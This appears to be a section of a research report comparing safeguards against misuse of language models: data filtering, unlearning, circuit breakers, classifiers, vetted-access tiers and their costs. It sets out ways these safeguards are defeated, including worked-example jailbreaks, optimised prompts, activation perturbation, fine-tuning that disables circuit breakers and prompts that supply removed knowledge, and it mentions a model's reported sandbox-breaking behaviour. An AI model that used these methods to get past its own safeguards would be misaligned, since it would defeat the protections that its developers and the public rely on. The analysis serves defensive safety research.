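The evidence fits this account but doesn't settle it. The experiments on toxic text used much smaller models than O'Brien's did, and the filters and measurements also differed. A multiple-choice virology test measures a model's knowledge, while a jailbreak test mostly measures whether it complies with harmful requests. A stronger test would use the same kind of filter to target a body of facts in one model and a tendency in an otherwise identical model.

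Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions selectively, but their document-filtered models didn't. This suggests that a model may not always need to know about a subject to refuse questions about it properly, and that how a developer filters may matter as much as the kind of content removed.

A model trained on filtered data may lack hazardous knowledge but still comply with harmful requests. It might invent a dangerous protocol when asked for one, and a novice might not notice. Filtering would also do little against threats or scam messages, which any fluent model can write. A classifier can recognise an explicit threat, but a scam email that imitates an ordinary invoice may contain nothing it can detect.

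### Working out what the filter removed

A model may recover even precise knowledge by inferring a missing fact from what it has learned. A better filter would help when a model learns a fact from text a filter missed, as GPT-2 did with French, but it can't stop the model from inferring one from documents the developer wants to keep.

A simple calculation shows why greater capability could matter. Suppose a model has to make k correct inferences to reconstruct a protocol, and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others:

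P(reconstruction) = pᵏ

If reconstructing the whole protocol takes five inferences, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time succeeds about 17% of the time, and one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds about 77% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real inferences depend on one another and a model may be able to check its work. Facts that people discovered only by experiment, like the bird-flu mutations, are much harder to infer, although a capable model might narrow down the possibilities.

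The published scaling evidence says little about this kind of inference. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they were comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one. The usual relationship between a model's prediction error and its training compute C is roughly

error ≈ k · C^(−a)

where k and a are constants. Filtering made a smaller for medical text. The filtered models fell further behind as compute increased, but a smaller exponent still means that error falls, only more slowly. A developer worried about a dangerous level of ability needs to know when the filtered model will reach that level, and a widening gap doesn't answer that. These models were also too small to be good subjects for studying complex reasoning.

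Opus 5's cyber skill rose without targeted training, which gives some reason to expect that stronger models could re-derive removed knowledge. But this evidence concerns a skill, and security text had not been filtered out of the model's training data. Biology may differ because more of its hazardous knowledge consists of experimental results. A model with a search tool may also not need to infer a missing fact that is still on the web.

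A model's ability to re-derive hazardous knowledge is less of a problem for a classifier on a hosted model than for knowledge removal. The classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so a dangerous protocol looks the same whether the model recalled it, found it online or worked it out.

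## What happens when the two approaches are tested side by side and combined?

Researchers have mostly tested classifiers and removal separately. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked classifiers that guarded versions of Claude, while O'Brien's group filtered language models that had 6.9 billion parameters and knew little biology to begin with. Comparing Claude's jailbreak rate with the small models' quiz scores wouldn't help a developer choose between the safeguards.

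A fair comparison would start from the same base model, because a model that knows more has more hazardous knowledge to block or remove. It would give attackers the same time, computing power and access. It would also hold the loss of ordinary usefulness equal, since any safeguard can look strong if it is strict enough. A classifier that blocked every biology question and a filter that dropped every biology paper would both do well on WMDP-Bio, but either would make the model much less useful to biologists.

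The ranking can also reverse under attack. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with models of the same size that they had treated with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random target. Before any attack, the RMU models looked much stronger because they predicted medical text far worse. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned all the models on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about two thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered model to match an unfiltered one, and a thirteenth as many as the token-removal model.

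### Filtering against circuit breakers

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They took their model trained on unfiltered data and added circuit breakers, which scramble a model's activations on hazardous content. They made a second version that also had latent adversarial training, and compared both with their models trained on filtered data. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens, and both approaches had similarly small effects on general benchmarks.

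The team then ran the same attacks on every model. In one, the prompt opened with sixteen worked examples. In another, a program started from a row of exclamation marks and searched for 20 steps for text that would get the model to answer 32 practice questions correctly. The team also perturbed the models' activations and fine-tuned the models, both of which require access to the weights. It then added circuit breakers to the filtered models and ran the attacks again.

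| Test | Better on its own | Effect of adding circuit breakers to a filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, multiple choice | Circuit breakers, slightly | Little change |
| Plain questions, cloze | Filtering, slightly | Little change |
| Sixteen worked examples | Circuit breakers | More resistant |
| Optimised prompt | Filtering, on average | Little change |
| Disturbed activations, multiple choice | Circuit breakers with latent adversarial training | More resistant |
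| Disturbed activations, cloze | Filtering | More resistant |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Filtering | Perhaps slightly more resistant |

The two question formats may favour different safeguards partly because a model can guess from the options in multiple-choice questions. Circuit breakers probably disrupt the model's processing of the whole question, including the options, so they impair its guessing as well as its recall. A filtered model can still guess from the options. Some of the circuit breakers' lead on multiple choice may therefore come from blocking good guesses, which matters little for safety.

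The prompt attacks were also fairly short. When Li and colleagues tested RMU, they ran an automated jailbreak for 2,500 steps on a single question, compared with 20 steps here. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst a model might do, so a longer search might change which safeguard performs better.

Combining the two approaches gave the best coverage overall. It helped mainly against attacks that used worked examples or disturbed the model's activations, which filtering alone had handled less well. The filtered models already scored close to chance on the plain cloze questions, so that test had almost no room to show a further benefit.

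Combining safeguards doesn't always help, however. The same team ran a similar comparison on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one trained on data without toxic or harmful text. A language model graded their answers to 250 harmful requests, giving higher scores for fuller compliance.

| Added safeguard | Worked examples, unfiltered model | Worked examples, filtered model | Fine-tuning, unfiltered model | Fine-tuning, filtered model |
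|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Circuit breakers with latent adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Filtering combined with plain circuit breakers gave the lowest score after fine-tuning, 0.38, which still means a good deal of compliance. Against worked examples, latent adversarial training cut the unfiltered model's score to 0.09 but left the filtered model at 0.70. The cause is unclear, and with only one pair of small models, the odd result could be due to chance. These filters also targeted a tendency to comply, which O'Brien's team thinks filtering handles badly. Even so, a developer can't assume that combining two useful safeguards will work better than using either alone.

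### When the attacker supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still get a hazardous fact from its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the collection of hazardous biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test closed-book, with only the questions, and open-book, with the source abstract in the prompt.

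The filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book test, in which the prompt contained the answer. The filtered models with circuit breakers resisted answering correctly, presumably because circuit breakers react to hazardous content whether it comes from the weights or from the user. The comparison has no model with circuit breakers alone, so it measures only what they add to filtering.

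The team then fine-tuned the models before giving them the open-book test, and every safeguard failed, including the combination. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breakers, which happened quickly even with Wikipedia text, and a filtered model without circuit breakers can use a hazardous passage like any other. Each safeguard covers a weakness in the other, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and not just send prompts, can exploit the two weaknesses in sequence.

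The staged attack may look somewhat stronger than it would be in practice, because the abstracts came from the same collection of papers that the team used in its main fine-tuning attack. A model fine-tuned on that collection would already have trained on the papers behind the questions.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that removed knowledge can return through the prompt. They write the problem as

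M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the unlearned model, and X̂ stands for inputs on the forbidden subject. With a suitable prompt in front of those inputs, the unlearned model behaves roughly like the original.

One example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows six simple features. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can restore it by asking about big striped cats. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete one of the five features that define a tiger, but each of those also helps define a cat or a zebra.

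The argument applies even to a model that never trained on the forbidden subject, because it can learn the subject from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter queries and responses as well as remove knowledge. They don't expect filtering to catch everything, because the danger in a request can depend on its context. They add that a refusal can help an attacker by revealing which recipes are useful for harm. The paper contains no experiments, so it can't show how often a real model would derive hazardous knowledge from a prompt in a subject as hard as virology.

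O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone able to find a hazardous passage could read it without the model. That is reasonable for their own test, where the abstract contained the answer. But they asked Claude for questions that need solid background knowledge, so answering them may have taken more than copying from the abstract.

The reply is weaker against the tiger example, in which the prompt contains nothing forbidden and the model does the reasoning. It also relies on the assumption that finding a text is most of the work. An agent with a search tool could compare dozens of papers that a novice wouldn't know to look for. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed despite having the internet, so they needed more than text. Adding models gave only a modest and uncertain benefit. The reply is probably right about looking up facts, but it will become less convincing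 as models get better at reasoning about what they read.

### Filtering with refusal training

Developers usually train a model to refuse hazardous requests whatever else they do, so they need to know whether filtering interferes with that training. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token removal made refusal training more effective, but loss masking led to slightly fewer medical refusals than no filtering, so not every kind of token filtering has this benefit.

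Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes on each model's activations to separate medical from non-medical text. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse than those on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. This suggests that classifier gates that rely on probes could still detect a subject the model knows little about. But filtered models are worse at telling medical fields apart, so a gate on one of them might have to block a whole subject instead of only its most dangerous part.

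From the refusal results, Rathi and Radford suggest that safeguards added during and after pretraining "can compound". The idea is easier to examine as a product:

P(useful hazardous answer) = P(request gets past the refusal) × P(answer is useful, if it does)

Filtering is meant to lower the second probability. The refusal experiment suggests that token removal may also lower the first for people who ask plainly, but Rathi and Radford measured refusals only on ordinary questions and didn't try to jailbreak the models. Filtering can also raise the first probability. In O'Brien's test of the chat models, worked examples succeeded more often against the model whose training data had excluded toxic text. That filtering removed examples of harmful behaviour rather than a body of facts, which may explain the difference.

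### A filtered model behind a classifier

Circuit breakers and refusals are part of the model's weights. A hosted service would more likely pair filtering with a separate classifier, and there is much less evidence on that pairing. Comparing guardrails with unlearning is not new, since *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* cites a 2024 paper on guardrails as a baseline for unlearning. But of the two main lines of evidence, the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues has no input or output classifier, and Anthropic's published red-teaming of its classifiers has no filtered model. Neither shows how a production classifier compares with a filtered version of the same model, or how well the two work together.

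There are reasons to expect a benefit from combining the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues argue that input classifiers can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all, so filtering could limit the harm from those that get through. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model may relearn a filtered subject from a few search results, but would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a classifier much more text to judge. An input classifier could also detect a hazardous paper pasted into the prompt, although this wouldn't help against a harmless description like that of the big striped cat.

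To test these arguments, a developer would need to compare unfiltered and filtered versions of one capable model, each with and without a classifier. The developer could also add unlearned versions with little extra compute, because they don't require another pretraining run.

Matching the loss of usefulness is harder, because a classifier wrongly blocks requests while filtering makes answers worse. Both effects fit into one measure:

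usefulness = (1 − share of legitimate requests blocked) × (share of the remaining answers that are correct)

A fair comparison would match the two approaches on usefulness. If a classifier blocks 3% of legitimate requests and the unfiltered model answers 80% of the rest correctly, then 77.6% of legitimate requests get correct answers (0.97 × 0.80). A model pretrained on filtered data, with no classifier, should therefore also answer about 77.6% correctly. It would be easier to adjust the classifier's threshold to match the filtered model than the reverse, because each new filter setting requires pretraining again. The legitimate requests should include many from virologists and vaccine researchers, since a general test could miss most of the lost usefulness.

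The team would assign attackers to the four versions at random and give each attacker the same number of hours. It could run one round with prompts alone, another in which attackers bring their own documents, and a third with hosted fine-tuning. Experts would have to check whether the answers were correct. A filtered model may make up a protocol that doesn't work, so counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success would understate how well filtering works.

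The results would then show whether the safeguards compound. In a made-up case, attackers succeed 80% of the time against the model with no safeguards, 4% with the classifier and 40% with filtering. If the two safeguards work independently, attackers should succeed against the combination

0.80 × (0.04 / 0.80) × (0.40 / 0.80) = 0.02

or 2% of the time. A higher rate would mean that the attacks that beat one safeguard tend to beat the other. A lower rate would mean that each makes the other more effective.

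Real rates are far lower. Bug bounty participants found high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's latest classifier system at a rate of about 0.005 per thousand queries. A standard power calculation suggests that reliably showing that filtering halves that rate would take roughly nine million queries against each version, while the bounty collected only 198,000. A more practical test could use a deliberately weakened classifier, or compare how much hazardous information each version outputs under a fixed set of jailbreaks that already work.

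Outside researchers could run a small version of this test now, because O'Brien's team released its filtered and unfiltered models. They would first have to do the instruction training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which the team skipped. These models also contain so little knowledge of hazardous biology that a classifier would have little to block. A convincing test would require a much more capable model, and few organisations can afford to pretrain one twice, with and without filtering.

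## Can vetted users keep capabilities that others are denied?

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus, and a security tester needs many of the same skills as a criminal hacker. Differential access gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. It is easy to combine with classifiers but hard to combine with removal.

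A classifier gate is separate from the model, so a developer can relax it for one account and keep it strict for the next while both use the same weights. A simple version of the rule is

block if score(exchange, field) > threshold(account, field)

A developer could set the classifier's blocking threshold high for cybersecurity and leave it at the usual level for biology when the user is a penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. A model pretrained on data with virology filtered out can't be adjusted this way, because the knowledge is missing for every user, including vaccine researchers. The developer could pretrain a second model on the full data for vetted users, but each further combination of permitted fields would take another pretraining run.

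### One model under two names

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. It has since done the same with versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos directly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and the weaker Opus models answer those requests instead.

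Most users lose little under this arrangement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

Biologists lose much more. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, because it handed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, so a team developing a treatment would want this kind of help.

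Security teams got access before life scientists did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April to protect critical software, and its members received Mythos 5 at launch. Life scientists had to wait for a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August, and researchers could apply by late November. Changing a classifier's settings for one account may be quick, but setting up a way to choose the accounts took months.

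### How Anthropic vets security teams

Since October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers, which Anthropic describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
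| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government helps with the review |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm needs proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's internal red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, must show that the company has a security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

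Organisations applying for the two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks, control their employees' devices and use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its access keys meet the tier's rules. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic appears to rely largely on the organisation's word.

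Approved users still have restrictions. Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester faces the same biology classifiers as before. Anthropic also keeps records of exchanges by default, for 30 days with Mythos, to look for misuse. It can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

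A security firm needs further approval before it can use this access to serve clients, and those clients can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, gives similarly limited access. Its business customers can have Mythos 5.2 search their code for vulnerabilities without joining the verification programme, but they have much less freedom than verified users to direct the model at other tasks.

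### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, the public and most Blue users get GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards. Red users get "reduced refusals" for authorised work such as penetration testing. Blue users also get them on GPT-6 Astra if their organisation has approval for Red, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only Red users get them.

Only organisations can apply for Red, which still has some safeguards. For Blue, OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Approval has no effect until an administrator or user turns Daybreak on, and users can leave it off for ordinary requests. They may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

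OpenAI also has separate models for vetted users. Earlier in 2026, it gave its highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities, so at least part of the difference between public and vetted access was in the weights. Access to its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red. Adding a skill by fine-tuning doesn't remove what the public model already knows, so the public model still needs its own safeguards.

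For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company. OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls, among other factors, when choosing institutions.

These arrangements let AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes as a new centre of power. Governments can also restrict access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the White House directive of 12 June banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension that followed cut off vetted defenders too. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, and Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations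 at launch. A foreign security team could therefore be refused access even if it passed every check of its competence.

### Building the tiers into the model

If a developer relaxes a classifier for some users, the model serving every user still contains all the hazardous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a removal method that still allows different levels of access. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), builds on Selective Gradient Masking, which steers hazardous knowledge into weights that the developer deletes after training. With GRAM, the developer keeps those weights, with a separate set for each dual-use field, and switches each set on only for users with clearance.

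Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes the activations of one token at a time. GRAM uses a large block as the core and adds a small block, or module, for each dual-use field. The layer's output is

h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of activations entering the blocks, E₁ is the core block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. A virologist would get the core and the virology module, and a member of the public would get only the core.

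During pretraining, a label on each batch of text decides which weights learn from it:

- On ordinary text, the core runs and learns. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module also ran and learned in a fifth of these batches, so that the core would get used to working with or without modules.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module learns from every batch, but the shared weights learned from only about half of them.

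Letting the shared weights learn from some virology text makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but leaves it with more virology knowledge when the module is off. Unlike a model trained on filtered data, a GRAM core has therefore learned from the dual-use text, and only experiments can show how much it retains.

Roland and colleagues measure this with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its prediction error on each field falls during training. For any other model,

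compute ratio = (steps the ordinary model needs to match this model's error) ÷ (steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final error)

This ratio is one minus Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty, so a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a penalty of 40%. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted fields and 0 for denied ones.

### What GRAM achieved

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and code. The four restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private codebase. Each field had about 40 million tokens. The team compared GRAM with five filtered models trained separately, one on only the core data and four on the core data plus one restricted field each.

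GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on the core data, the permitted field and the denied fields. Switching on all four modules together didn't worsen performance in any permitted field, although no more than one module had run at a time during training. Because each of the four modules can be switched on or off independently, a single training run can produce 16 access profiles.

Roland and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on about 500,000 tokens of text from a denied field. GRAM with its module off resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model, while fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forbidden text. The team warns that this budget represents a limited attacker, and that substantially more data or compute should partly restore the knowledge even in filtered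 models. O'Brien's group attacked its filtered models with 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many, and GRAM has not been tested against a comparable attack.

Like Selective Gradient Masking, GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, the compute ratio on denied fields was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM's ratio is still far from zero, probably in part because predicting a virology paper takes a good deal of general English and science. The ratio can therefore stay high even if much of the specialist knowledge is gone.

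To test the method in larger models, the team trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. Virology was the only permitted field in these tests. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on denied fields, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The team's explanation is that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, whereas large ones learn specialist content that they can't get from ordinary text.

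The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the comparison favored them because the attacker had 500,000 tokens at every size, which was a smaller fraction of the pretraining data for larger models. The team trained the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the rest, which the team attributes to its training settings.

The fivefold saving over filtering comes from simple counting:

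cost of filtering = number of profiles × cost of one pretraining run

cost of GRAM = cost of one pretraining run

With five profiles, GRAM needs a fifth of the compute of training a separate model for each, and adding more profiles requires no extra training compute. A developer who wanted only two models, one for the public and one for everybody with clearance, would use half the compute. A simpler option that takes about as much compute as GRAM is to pretrain one model on filtered data and then train a low-rank adapter for each restricted field. In the team's experiments, the adapters did about as well as GRAM with one field on, but generally got worse when combined. The team cautions that small amounts of specialist data favoured the adapters.

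These results don't yet show that the method would work in a product. The models had no instruction training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. They measured prediction error, not success at dangerous tasks. They trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and left ordinary code in the core's training data, so the experiment can't show whether a module could contain the ability to write exploits. They also accept that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted skill overlaps heavily with a permitted one, which is usual in cybersecurity.

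### A private library for trusted users

A developer could also give everyone the same filtered model and give trusted users a private library of dual-use documents. A search tool would add relevant passages to the prompt, and the model would use them to answer. The documents the filter removed would be a first draft of the library, although experts would need to take out a lot of irrelevant material.

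The closest evidence that this could work is O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, but trusted researchers would want more than answers read back from an abstract, such as help comparing twenty papers or explaining a failed experiment. Casper and colleagues question whether filtered models can use what they find. That is a bigger problem here than it was for an attacker, because the library is supposed to restore the model's full usefulness.

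The library also needs exceptions to other safeguards. An input classifier would tend to block a prompt full of hazardous passages unless the developer relaxed it for that account. Circuit breakers would cause the same problem, since they stopped O'Brien's filtered models from using the abstracts. A developer can't switch them off for one user without serving a second version of the weights.

### How each arrangement fails

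No published experiment compares these arrangements after a breach, but their designs suggest what an attacker would get.

| Failure | Relaxed classifier | Modules | Private library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a trusted account | The relaxed field, and other fields with a jailbreak | The fields switched on for that account | The documents that account can open |
| A vetted user turns hostile | The same | The same | The same, plus copies of the documents |
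| The weights leak | Everything | Everything, once the thief switches the modules on | What the filter missed, unless the library leaks too |

Someone who steals a cyber tester's account can do whatever the tester could. If the tester's access comes from relaxed classifiers, the model still knows hazardous biology, and only the biology safeguards prevent the thief from extracting it. If the access comes from modules, a jailbreak could extract only the biology that remained in the core. This is the strongest reason for a hosted service to prefer modules, though it depends on how cleanly training separated the fields.

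Developers mostly try to make the theft harder. Red Team and Specialized Access don't allow long-lived keys, and they cap the number of users, which limits how many logins a thief can target. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks that requests come from an approved network address. These precautions are reasonable, given that Anthropic reports people using thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities, though those accounts weren't vetted.

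Vetting protects less well against a trusted user who turns hostile, because an identity check can't predict what someone will do later. Their harmful requests may look just like their legitimate work. A known identity is a deterrent, and records let the developer notice a pattern and close the account, but the user keeps whatever they have already learned. They could also train an open-weight model on the restricted model's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with harmless chemistry.

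Privacy concessions make this case harder. Some customers in Anthropic's programme are exempt from data retention, which leaves fewer records to investigate afterwards. Anthropic's planned replacement stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there, but by default the customer does any human review. That arrangement works if one employee misuses the model and the employer is honest, but much less well if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse.

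If the weights of Fable leaked, the thief would also have Mythos. GRAM would offer little more protection if the thief also got its modules, because Roland and colleagues found that turning a module's switch from zero back up to one restores the model's ability in that field to the ordinary model's level without any training. A developer could publish only the core as an open-weight model and keep the modules on its own servers, but the servers that answer trusted users need both, so a thief who reached those servers would get the core and the modules.

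If the model leaked, the private library would be the safest of the three, because the filtered model would still lack most of the hazardous knowledge. But the library would be easy to steal. A collection as large as the 305 million tokens O'Brien's group used for its attack would fit on a memory stick, and an expert would already have picked out the documents an attacker most needs.

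## What does each approach cost to run and to repair?

Vetting can spare some users a safeguard's side effects, but the developer still has to pay for the safeguard. A classifier uses computation on every exchange for as long as people use the model. Removal uses its computation before the model is finished, but afterwards users can't get some knowledge from the model. The approaches also differ in how quickly a developer can correct a mistake.

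### What a classifier adds to each exchange

Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A company running its model on 1,000 servers would therefore need about 237 more for the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues write that the added computation and refusals limited how practical the system was to deploy. They compared the computation used by four designs, setting the older type, with separate input and output classifiers, at 100.

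| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Refusals per hundred million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 73,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 38,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 36,000 |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 50,000 |

The older system used a small model to check answers, while the exchange classifier used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read both the prompt and the answer. This made the system harder to get past but about 50% more expensive to run, though the cost later fell.

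The cascade then cut the cost 5.4-fold. A newer and better optimised version of the large classifier would have cut it threefold without any cascade. The rest of the saving came from using a model about a third of that size to screen all the traffic, so that the large one read only a tenth of it. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs roughly

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

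The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the 0.43 therefore came from screening ordinary conversations.

The linear probe removed nearly all of that computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the team estimates that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many. When the probe screened traffic first, the large classifier had to read only 5.5% of it, and total computation fell another eightfold.

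The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the older type of system, the saving is about 29-fold. If that older system had the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add about 0.8% to the compute needed to run the model. This is only an estimate, because the two teams' versions of the older system may have differed.

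In a like-for-like comparison, the final system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the older system's. Cunningham's team measured a rate of 0.05% for the final system in a month-long shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without affecting the answers. The team compared this with the earlier 0.38%, but its own version of the older system had a rate of 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it, so the main gain from the last step was less computation, along with a lower rate of successful attacks.

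### What removal adds to training

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that costs less than $6,000. The cost was low because the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, cleared more than nine tenths of the documents.

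The percentage should be lower for a larger model, because training takes more computation per token while filtering takes the same amount. A frontier developer might want a larger and more accurate classifier, however, which would raise the percentage. The percentage excludes the cost of collecting expert labels and of training test models to check whether a filter works.

Selective Gradient Masking, which steers hazardous knowledge into weights that the developer later deletes, adds more. Shilov and colleagues put its compute penalty on general knowledge at 5% in one part of their paper and 6% in another. To make up for it, a developer would have to train for longer:

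extra training = 1 / (1 − penalty) − 1

Making up for a 5% penalty takes about 5% more training. The same method had a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the subjects closest to the biology it removed. Making up for that would take about 61% more computation, if the penalty stayed the same at larger budgets. A developer would be more likely to add medical text, or to skip the extra training and accept a model that is worse at medicine and less useful to doctors and chemists.

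These penalties come from models with 254 million parameters, and nobody has published the equivalent for a frontier model.

### A break-even example

The developer pays for a classifier in proportion to use and for removal once, so there is some amount of use at which they cost the same. The following arithmetic is illustrative. Let one unit be the computation of the whole pretraining run. Let I be the computation that the model uses to answer users over its lifetime, and c the classifier's overhead. Then

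classifier cost = c × I

and a removal method that costs R breaks even at

I = R / c

For c, the example uses 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers and 0.83% for the 2026 system, which is the unrounded estimate from above. The filter's share of training compute is also 0.83%, by coincidence. The last row of the table assumes that the filter failed and the developer filtered the data again and repeated the entire pretraining run.

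| Removal method | Cost R | Break-even use, 2025 classifiers | Break-even use, 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.0083 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.05 | 0.21 | 6 |
| Filtering and one full retraining | 1.017 | 4.3 | 122 |

If users consume five times as much computation as pretraining did, the 2025 classifiers would use 1.19 times the pretraining computation, slightly more than filtering the data and retraining the model once. The 2026 system would use about 0.04 times the pretraining computation. Filtering would use even less if it worked the first time, but with one retraining it would use about 24 times as much as the 2026 system.

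The developer can also ask how likely a retraining would have to be for filtering to lose its advantage. If q is the probability of needing one, the expected costs are equal when

0.0083 + q × 1.0083 = 0.0415

which gives q ≈ 0.033. Under these assumptions, filtering uses less computation than the 2026 classifiers only if the chance of a full retraining is below about 3%.

The fivefold figure for lifetime use is an assumption, and actual use varies enormously between models. Developers also rarely need to retrain a model just to fix its filter, because one that trains a new model every few months can put the better filter into the next one. The main drawback is then the delay, during which the flawed model is still in use. The example also compares computation as if both safeguards gave the same protection, which they don't. Its most useful result is that the 2026 savings removed most of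 the financial case for filtering a hosted model. Either safeguard now takes around 1% or less of the computation it is measured against, so the choice depends more on mistakes and repairs.

### Who bears the mistakes

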